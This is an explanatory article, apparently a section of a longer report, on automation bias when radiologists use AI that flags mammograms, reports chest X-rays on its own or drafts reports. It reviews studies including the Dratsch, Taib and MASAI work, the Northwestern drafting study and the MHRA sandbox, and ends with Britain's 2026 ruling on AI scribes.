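UC San Diego Health tells patients about AI drafts even when a physician has reviewed them, which California's law doesn't require. Its notice, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, says that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named physician. If every reply that starts from a draft carries this notice, the word "edited" will be wrong whenever the physician sends the draft unchanged. Saying only "reviewed" would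 be safer, provided the physician did review the draft.

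## AI that flags or ranks medical images for radiologists

Image-analysis software can affect where radiologists look and what they decide through a flag, a score or the absence of a mark, even though it usually gives them no draft to correct.

The software can do several jobs, and some products do more than one.

| What the software does | What the radiologist sees | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
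| Reorders the reading list, so that a suspected brain bleed comes first | All the images, with an alert | Having read the images, but not how long the scan waited |
| Marks suspected findings or scores the scan | All the images, plus the marks or score | Having read the images and decided which marks to accept |
| Decides how many radiologists read the scan | All the images, sometimes without a colleague's opinion | Having read the images, perhaps as the only person to do so |
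| Reports scans that it classes as normal | Nothing | No radiologist signs |

Reordering scans changes the least, because a radiologist still reads every one, although a scan that the software fails to flag may wait longer. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that looks for bleeding in the skull. Only 18.5% thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and a third thought the extra work outweighed the benefits. Half trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed.

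Those answers suggest that radiologists are hard to mislead. In experiments, they have followed wrong advice much more often.

### The Dratsch experiment

In the classic 2023 test, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

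| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, averaging more than 15 years in practice, got fewer than half of the 12 right. The radiologists rejected about one in five correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to accept a category that was too high, which in practice could mean unnecessary tests.

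The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these percentages to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong unrealistically often. It's unclear which way the high error rate affects the result. A radiologist who sees an error in nearly every third case has more chance to become suspicious than one who sees an error once in several hundred. A bigger problem is that every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 the same radiologists would have read correctly without it.

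### When the software fails to mark a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers chose the cases so that the product had missed the cancer in 14 and had marked something harmless in another 14.

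Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. They had already seen the cases once, which should, if anything, have made the second reading easier.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. With AI, readers looking at the missed cancers paused on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, thinks this explains the result, writing in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that "the visual search itself contracted". But the change in eye movements was very small compared with the fall in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

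The readers did better when the software had marked something harmless. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% in those cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when reading alone. With AI, only two did, even though it displayed three marks. The marks had scores of 10 to 35 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers, which would mean they were still relying on the software.

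This was a small study of one product, and most of the readers had little practice with AI. Two thirds of the cases were cancers, compared with fewer than one in 100 in real screening. The study is good evidence that a missing mark can mislead experienced readers, but the effect could be quite different in size in a clinic.

A week later the same journal published a much more favourable result. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, general radiologists who used AI found cancers at a rate close to that of breast specialists. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured performance over all the mammograms and the other picked out cases where the software was wrong.

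### Where the experiments disagree

Studies of false flags have produced mixed results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the software wrongly flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. The rate for very experienced readers didn't change, which is more encouraging than Dratsch's result, but each group provided only 30 such readings with AI and 30 without.

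EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* summarises a study in which AI made four of five radiologists more confident and three of them faster, but didn't improve their overall accuracy. With some products, some radiologists became less accurate on certain conditions because they reported more findings that weren't there.

Radiologists can also trust software too little. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, which involved about 55,000 women, an AI system read each mammogram alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that clinicians called women back for more tests in 4.6% of cases when only the AI had flagged the mammogram, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist had, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

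*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how second readers treated a first opinion from AI and one from a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI, after adjusting for how often each first reader was right. The second readers also dismissed a few correct AI warnings. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

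Together, the studies suggest that radiologists defer to software more in some situations than in others. They seem fairly willing to question a mark they can see, especially if they're experienced. When the software fails to mark an abnormality, they have no mark to question, much as a doctor has no text to correct when a drafted note leaves something out.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on how AI performs in actual screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but a shortage of breast radiologists makes this difficult. The trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed two readers.

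Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
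3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to read the images before turning the marks on.
4. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists were to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The table's screening results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and its final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). The counts of interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next round, come from Lund University's *AI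 support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a large randomised trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

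The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. There were 12% fewer with AI-supported screening, but the difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", therefore overstates the evidence. The trial was designed to establish that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it did.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. It rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared before the next round. Finding them early may still help, and most were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Some might never have caused harm, but Hernström and colleagues found no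 increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, the type most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and nearly all of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Many Swedish regions have nonetheless started using AI this way. In Britain, a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing software as a replacement for the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

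In the MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues wanted the software to influence radiologists by introducing a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms and common among high-scoring ones should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. The radiologists did not simply follow the scores, though, and recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the software had rated extra high risk.

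### An example with 10,000 mammograms

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 have cancer, close to the rate in MASAI's AI group. The software flags 80% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the healthy women unflagged (its specificity). These round numbers are roughly consistent with earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, in which the top tenth of scores included 87–90% of the cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers.

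| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 64 | 16 |
| Healthy women | 992 | 8,928 |
| Total | 1,056 | 8,944 |
| Chance of cancer | About 1 in 17 | 1 in 559 |

If one radiologist reads each unflagged mammogram and two read each flagged one, radiologists do 11,056 readings instead of 20,000. This 45% reduction is almost the same as in MASAI.

About 94% of the flags are false. A radiologist rejects 15 or 16 flags for every real cancer, so dismissing them soon becomes routine. Cancers still turn up often enough to keep the work varied and hold the radiologist's attention.

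Unflagged scans are harder to concentrate on. Readers in the study by Taib and colleagues spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks. At that speed, a radiologist would read unflagged scans for almost four hours between cancers. If they miss one, they won't find out that day, and perhaps not for a year or two. Each scan they clear correctly also confirms that the software was right, as it is for 558 of every 559 unflagged scans.

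### How results can improve while readers follow wrong advice

Among the same 10,000 women, AI can help overall even if it causes radiologists to miss more of the cancers it doesn't flag. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 75% of the cancers that the software flags and 71% of those it doesn't. With the software, the radiologist finds 90% of the flagged cancers but only 39% of the others. The 71% and 39% come from Taib and colleagues, and the 75% and 90% are assumptions.

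| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 48 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 59 | 64 |

The radiologist finds about five more cancers overall, even though automation bias nearly halves the number they find in the unflagged pile, because the software flags four times as many cancers as it misses. Under these assumptions, AI leads to a net gain in cancers found as long as it raises detection among the flagged cancers from 75% to at least 83%.

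The results of MASAI and the reader studies are compatible. Dratsch made 30% of the suggestions wrong, and Taib and colleagues chose a set in which the software had missed 14 of 40 cancers. Both studies needed many errors because they were measuring what happens when the advice is wrong. MASAI measured the overall effect under ordinary conditions, where most scans are normal and most advice about them is right.

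But in the example, AI helps the radiologist find about ten women's cancers that would otherwise have been missed, and leads the radiologist to miss about five other women's cancers that would otherwise have been found. Those five women get a normal result signed by a radiologist, and in a MASAI-style programme there is no second radiologist to catch the mistake. A hospital that tracks only the total number of cancers found will see an improvement and won't notice these misses.

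Better software might not help those five much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The share of cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% for screen-detected cancers, which radiologists were already finding, but went from 45.0% to 44.5% for interval cancers. The newer version will also give radiologists more reason to trust a low score, and the cancers that still get one are often difficult for humans to find too.

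### Ways to reduce the effect

An experiment led by Pesapane suggests that it isn't enough for radiologists to read the images before looking at the AI's opinion. This is the usual advice, and Pesapane calls it the cheapest protection available.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms once alone, once with AI, and once with AI plus heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the software. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong advice 36.1% of the time when they saw it first, and changed their opinion to match it 33.9% of the time when they had formed their own first.

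Heatmaps worked better, cutting both rates to about 17%. The drop may overstate their value, because the session with heatmaps came last and the radiologists had more practice by then. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and there were only six readers. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the software's result but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

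Reading the image before seeing the software's result is probably still worthwhile, provided the radiologist records that first opinion. The hospital can then see when the software changed the radiologist's mind and whether the software was right. The order of reading may also matter in court. AJMC (2026) reports that researchers have begun testing this with mock juries.

Software can also withhold its assessment until the radiologist has decided, then flag possible mistakes. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists got an alert if they had called a mammogram normal and the software had rated it highly suspicious. Alerts that they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But the same software labelled many mammograms as normal before anyone read them, which could discourage a careful search.

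Another approach is to make the software flag more. Taib and colleagues advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. Suppose a lower threshold in the example above raises sensitivity to 90% and reduces specificity to 80%. Cancers in the unflagged pile fall from 16 to eight, but false flags double to 1,984. Reading also slows down. In the British study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more.

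Several groups want software to show when it is unsure. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), one team is developing ways to predict this uncertainty so that radiologists get advice only when it is likely to help. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* that a system presented at RSNA's conference in December had a sensitivity of 93%, and that 94.6% of the patients it cleared did not have cancer. The 94.6% figure must come from a test set with many cancers, because more than 99% of all women in ordinary screening do not have cancer. Neither figure measures whether the system makes radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice.

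Clinicians who review an AI's findings can overrule it even when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used mammograms from 50,000 British women to test AI in place of the second radiologist, with human arbitrators settling disagreements. The results were about as good as with two radiologists. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it when it flagged some women whose cancers were found later, before or at the next screening.

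Whichever design a hospital chooses, its software may become less accurate without anyone noticing. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Even an update to the mammography machine can change the AI's performance, and radiologists who are used to good results may not notice.

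### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

If radiologists find it hard to read unflagged images attentively, a hospital might ask whether they should read them at all. When ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, it issues the final report without a radiologist seeing the images. It sends all other chest X-rays to a radiologist. Sectra's product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, describes the X-rays that ChestLink reports on its own as "signed off automatically".

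Oxipit's ChestLink received a European CE mark in 2022, which allows its use in 32 countries (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). The mark shows that a product complies with EU law, but it doesn't mean that hospitals in those countries have adopted it. In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, Hardian Health, a medical software consultancy, calls the approval a significant breakthrough but prefers the term "partial autonomy" because the software reports only normal scans. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

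Oxipit said ChestLink could automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. A Danish study of 1,529 patients, summarised by AuntMinnie, found a much smaller share. Radiologists classed 429 of the X-rays as normal, and the software confidently classed 120 of those as normal, or 7.8% of the total. Savings should be larger where more patients are healthy, such as in primary care.

Oxipit's 2022 press release, *Oxipit Chestlink Autonomous AI Application Misses No Critical Findings in Real-World Clinical Test*, covers a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care. It reports a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. Presumably, the software passed 99.8% of abnormal X-rays to a radiologist and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. If 3,000 of the X-rays had been abnormal, the software would have cleared about six of them as normal. According to the release, none of the misses was critical.

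British researchers have since compared ChestLink's classifications with 82,761 chest X-ray reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. This test was much larger, but the researchers used another program to sort the reports, and a report won't include an abnormality that its author missed.

These studies compare software with radiologists' judgements on existing scans. None randomly assigned patients to an automatic or a human report and tracked their outcomes, as MASAI did for screening. Autonomous reporting is honest in that it doesn't put a radiologist's name on a scan they may have barely looked at, but it loses whatever that radiologist would have found. In the British mammography study, readers with AI still caught 39% of the cancers that the software had missed.

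The images remain available, so a hospital can have radiologists reread a sample of the scans that the software cleared. But if one in 1,000 of those scans contains a missed abnormality, rereading 300 would probably find none. The hospital would have to reread about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and its radiologists would have to read the long runs of normal scans that the software was supposed to spare them.

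## AI-drafted radiology reports

Unlike ChestLink, most software that writes radiology reports produces a draft for a radiologist to edit and sign. A report usually has two main parts. The findings describe what the images show, often organ by organ, and the impression is a short conclusion for the doctor who ordered the scan. Software can draft the whole report from the images, or it can draft the impression from findings that a radiologist has already dictated. The two kinds of draft look much the same on the screen, but the radiologist has to check them differently.

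### From an image to text

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital health system in Illinois, built to draft X-ray reports. The software places the new X-ray beside an earlier one in a single square picture. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts them into numbers that represent their content. A text decoder, which is a small language model, then writes the report a word or part of a word at a time, based on the image, the text so far and a few details such as the reason for the examination. The decoder also gets the radiologist's name, presumably so that the draft matches that person's usual wording. A draft takes about three seconds.

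Models that draft radiology reports learn from old reports, and radiologists leave some findings out of those. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) had two radiologists reread chest X-rays from a public collection. When at least one of them saw an enlarged heart, the original report didn't mention it in 43.8% of cases. The original radiologists may have had good reasons, for example if the enlarged heart was already known. But a model trained on these reports learns that an enlarged heart often needs no comment, and will probably leave it out of its drafts too.

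When a radiologist checked 20 drafts from the research model *MAIRA-2* (2024), 15 of the 25 corrections added missing information. Most corrections were minor, but two of the omissions were significant. The radiologist compared the drafts to the work of a junior or mid-level resident, which a senior should check before sign-off.

Many radiologists start from a template with a normal statement for each part of the body, so an AI draft that misses fluid around the lungs may incorrectly include the sentence "No pleural effusion". The radiologist can compare that sentence with the image, though it's easy to skim past among a dozen other normal statements. If the template doesn't cover the missed finding, the draft may have no sentence about it to check.

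### From dictated findings to a conclusion

When software drafts only the impression, the radiologist has already looked at the images without a draft and described the findings. The language model writes the impression from that description. It can drop a finding, swap left and right or recommend unsuitable treatment, but the radiologist can catch these errors by comparing the impression with the findings on the same page. If the radiologist overlooked a fracture, the impression will lack it too, but the software didn't cause the miss.

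A draft based on the images can affect how the radiologist looks at them. The radiologist has to check each statement against the scan, then search the scan for anything the draft omits. That search should take about as long as it would without a draft, so the easiest way to save time is to cut it short. Mammogram readers found fewer cancers when software failed to mark them, and a fluent draft that omits a tumour could plausibly have a similar effect.

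### Products at the end of 2026

Reporting tools that work with the radiologist's own dictation are becoming common. Rad AI projects that its reporting software will reach 20% of the U.S. radiology market, equivalent to more than 80 million examinations a year (Imaging Technology News, *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market*, 2026). DeepHealth's Reporting Pro combines speech recognition with AI findings, measurements and AI-written impressions (Imaging Technology News, *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing*, 2026).

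HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June, collects findings from other AI models that the practice has chosen and puts them into the radiologist's own template (Imaging Technology News, *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). The draft can therefore include only what those models look for.

Several companies are seeking US approval for software that drafts reports directly from images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given at least three of them a "breakthrough device" designation. Cognita's chest X-ray model was reportedly the first generative AI in radiology to get one (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc followed in June with a feature that would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that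 reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai announced its designation in late November.

A breakthrough designation gives companies regular access to the FDA while the agency decides how to regulate generative AI, according to a news story that the Connecticut Hospital Association reposted. It doesn't permit them to sell the product. The press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) states that the company's drafting software is for investigational use only, and that just 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation. DeepHealth received FDA clearance for a chest X-ray product in September, but Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities rather than drafting reports.

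### What happened when radiologists edited drafts

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, created their own drafts so that they could control the errors. They used GPT-4 to insert findings from 20 real chest CT reports into a standard template, and planted one to three invented or missing findings in half of the drafts. One radiologist and two residents reported all 20 scans, sometimes starting from a draft and sometimes from a template that described a normal chest.

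With drafts, the median time from opening a case to signing it fell from 573 to 435 seconds. Another radiologist found about eight clinically significant errors in the 30 reports that started from drafts and 11 in the 29 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roughly half of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, so the readers probably corrected many of them, but Acosta and colleagues don't report how many remained, so the catch rate can't be calculated.

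The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not. This would have drawn attention to invented findings, but where the draft missed a finding, it could describe the area as normal with no highlighting. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

In the Northwestern study, radiologists used drafts from an AI model to report 11,980 X-rays in clinical practice between November 2023 and April 2024. Huang and colleagues compared these with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using the model. Mean documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. A control group without drafts showed no clear change, which suggests that the drafts caused the reduction, although the researchers didn't assign the drafts at random.

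The number of words the radiologists changed equaled 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays.

Colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports, half of them written before the model was in use, without knowing which had started from a draft. They found no difference in accuracy or in the number of omissions. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the drafted reports and 16 of the others. These results are reassuring about common errors but can't rule out an increase in rare ones. If drafts doubled the rate of dangerous misses from one in 200 reports to one in 100, the 400 drafted reports reviewed would contain about four instead of two. Corrections are also a weak measure because they include only errors that somebody notices after the radiologist has signed.

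Three other tests, shown in the last three rows of the table, show how much the time saved can vary. In row order, they come from *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* and *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. The table's first and last rows give medians, and the others give means.

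| Scans and readers | Seconds per report without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, three readers, simulated drafts | 573 | 435 |
| X-rays at Northwestern | 189 | 160 |
| Chest X-rays, three radiologists | 114 | 105 |
| Brain tumour MRI, one neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience | 86 | 56 |
| Chest X-rays in everyday practice | 120 | 32 |

The 9-second saving in the third row could be due to chance. One of those three radiologists was 27% faster with drafts and another was 9% slower.

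In the last row, the median time for normal chest X-rays fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. An experienced radiologist may be able to recognise a normal chest that quickly. But the saving was largest for X-rays with no reported findings, and that group would include any abnormal X-ray that both the draft and the radiologist took for normal.

The most favourable result on accuracy comes from a test of Aidoc's drafting platform, First Read, on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when they used the drafts. As with mammograms, though, the total number of errors can fall even if radiologists miss more of the abnormalities that the software also missed.

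Harrison.ai's figures have the same limitation. In the company's own validation, its drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. To judge sign-off, a hospital would also need to know what share of the abnormalities missing from a draft a radiologist still finds while editing it.

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The reviewers noted missing findings in 18.5% of evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of evaluations of radiologists' reports. A radiologist who has learned that AI drafts are nearly as good as radiologists' reports may check them less carefully for missing findings.

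Some hospitals have two people check an AI draft. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a workflow in which radiologists paste the AI's text into the reporting system and edit it, then a senior physician reviews and signs the report. This adds a check, but the senior physician may not know which sentences the radiologist wrote and which came from the AI. If the radiologist accepted a sentence without looking closely at the image, asking them what they saw won't help much.

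### Twelve radiologists proofreading without images

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted how many planted errors radiologists caught when they had only the text of the reports. The test used 100 Chinese emergency reports containing 64 errors. In twelve of these, a word or phrase was left out, such as "fracture" in place of "no fracture".

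Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions, with an average of 62%. The four senior radiologists averaged 75%, the four attending radiologists 67% and the four residents 44%. (The study's abstract gives 25% for one resident, but the detailed results show that no resident found fewer than five of the 12.)

Noticing a missing word is easier than noticing a finding that a draft never mentions, because a missing word often makes the report contradict itself. In one real example from the study, the findings describe thickened sinuses with fluid in them, but the impression is "Normal study". A careful reader can spot that without seeing the scan. If neither section mentioned the sinuses, the report would be consistent, and the radiologist would have to find the abnormality on the images, just as they would without a draft. Fox and colleagues, who collected published figures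 on how often people detect omissions, also attribute the higher figures to easier tasks.

The 62% is therefore a poor guide to how well radiologists check drafts based on images. It's more relevant to AI-written impressions, which the signer can compare with the findings. Even there it's an imperfect guide, because the radiologist has usually just seen the scan and real reports contain fewer errors than these did.

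Proofreading also took a long time, from 109 seconds per report for the fastest radiologist to 193 for the slowest. By comparison, Northwestern's radiologists took an average of 160 seconds to document an X-ray with a draft. The Chinese test included CT and MRI reports, which tend to be longer than X-ray reports, but a thorough proofread could still use up the time that a draft saves.

Software could do some of this work. The language model DeepSeek-R1 found three of the 12 omissions at first, and all 12 after the researchers gave it six example reports. It flagged 207 of 800 real reports that no senior had yet reviewed, and 117 of the flags were correct. Omissions were the most common type of error.

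### How radiologists and an AI judge classified errors

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tested whether an AI judge could assess AI-written impressions. The test was part of a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products with the regulator before using them on patients. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the work with Philips, whose AutoImpression software was still at an early stage.

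The judge scored each impression from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Two radiologists then marked whether they agreed with each score. The results cover 70 impressions, or 140 verdicts per quality, although the report elsewhere describes a sample of 35.

| Quality | Meaning | Verdicts agreeing with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The text is concise and well organised | 117 (84%) |
| Groundedness | The text comes from the findings, with nothing invented | 109 (78%) |
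| Accuracy | The facts and values are correct | 105 (75%) |
| Completeness | All the relevant information is there | 91 (65%) |

Agreement was lowest for completeness, which the MHRA found the judge tended to confuse with groundedness. If an impression left out a finding, the judge lowered its groundedness score. The radiologists counted the omission against completeness and thought the impression could still be fully grounded, since everything in it came from the findings.

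This could mislead a hospital that relies on the scores. If an impression omits a lung nodule but invents nothing, a low groundedness score could still lead the hospital to think that the software makes things up. It might then tell its radiologists to watch for invented findings when they should be looking for missing ones. AI judges of clinic notes are also weak on omissions, though mainly because they failed to detect them.

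The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that included recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were appropriate. Some impressions recommended surgery, which the radiologists considered outside their role. The MHRA warned that when one language model assesses another, it may reinforce errors instead of checking for them independently.

### Reading the images before or after the draft

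Studying the images before opening the draft should make omissions easier to catch, as it should when a senior checks a resident's report.

The experiments on editing drafts don't show whether radiologists catch more errors when they look at the images before reading the draft or after. Neither Acosta and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues fixed the order or compared the two. In the closest evidence, a mammogram experiment led by Pesapane, radiologists followed wrong AI advice almost as often when they had formed their own opinion first as when they hadn't. But they were choosing a category, and the experiment didn't test whether listing their own findings first helps radiologists notice when a draft omits one.

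Reading the scan first also adds time if the radiologist records an opinion before opening the draft. If this step took 30 seconds, it would cancel out the average saving of 29 seconds at Northwestern, but only about a fifth of the 138 seconds saved in the chest CT experiment. The extra step therefore looks more practical for complicated scans, which also have more findings to miss.

The radiologist can also write the full report alone and then compare it with the AI's draft. This gives up most of the time saving, but the draft could catch some of the radiologist's own misses. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, draft guidance for British radiologists, treats reporting before AI analysis as a rare event. It suggests that the radiologist may want to look at the images again and amend the report, while being aware of anchoring.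 Anchoring can bias radiologists towards their own report as well as towards the AI's output, because someone who has just finished a report may be reluctant to change it.

Hospitals could test whether it matters if radiologists see the AI draft before or after entering their findings. They could hide the draft for a random sample of scans until the radiologist had entered their findings, and show it immediately for the rest. Another radiologist could read all the scans without seeing the draft or the final report. Northwestern's system already logs each draft, the final report and the time taken, so the main extra work would be the second reading.

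## Britain's 2026 decision that note-drafting software is not a medical device

Companies that want to sell software for drafting radiology reports from images are seeking approval from the US device regulator. Most makers of AI scribes don't need such approval. The status of scribes in Britain was unclear until 29 July 2026, when the regulator, the MHRA, confirmed that software which only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The main checks on drafts from these products are the clinician's review and whatever the hospital does itself.

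### From April 2025 to July 2026

NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes on 27 April 2025. Under that guidance, a product that only produced a transcript was probably not a medical device, since a qualified user could easily check the text, but one that also used generative AI to summarise the transcript probably was. A product's status therefore depended partly on how hard its output was to verify. This fits the evidence on sign-off fairly well, because facts missing from a summary are among the hardest errors to find.

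NHS England also set up a registry of suppliers, which listed 19 companies in January 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. To join, a supplier had to register its product with the MHRA as a Class I device, the lowest class. The law requires certification by an outside body only from Class IIa upwards, so even under the old policy, device law didn't require anyone outside the company to test whether a Class I scribe's notes were accurate.

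Companies and hospitals still found the position unclear. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Digital Health's *Commission launched to help accelerate NHS use of AI* (2025) reported that regulatory uncertainty was holding back adoption of scribes.

The MHRA published its decision in July in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026); "ambient voice technology" is the usual official term for AI scribes. The same day, the heads of the MHRA and of NHS England's technology division explained the decision to hospital chief executives in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

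NHS England also revised its guidance that day to match, but the revision looks incomplete. According to a box in the new version's appendix, a product using generative AI for summarising still "likely would qualify as a medical device", and one that generates letters or clinical codes that inform decisions may also qualify. A hospital that reads both documents will get opposite answers about an ordinary AI scribe. It should presumably follow the MHRA, which enforces device law and whose position NHS England endorsed in the letter.

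Lawyers and doctors disagree about how much changed. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) calls the guidance a clarification of how the MHRA already applied the law. The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital physicians, calls it a departure from previous NHS guidance. Both can be right, because the law stayed the same but a requirement that NHS England had placed on suppliers no longer applies.

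### How the MHRA decides what is a device

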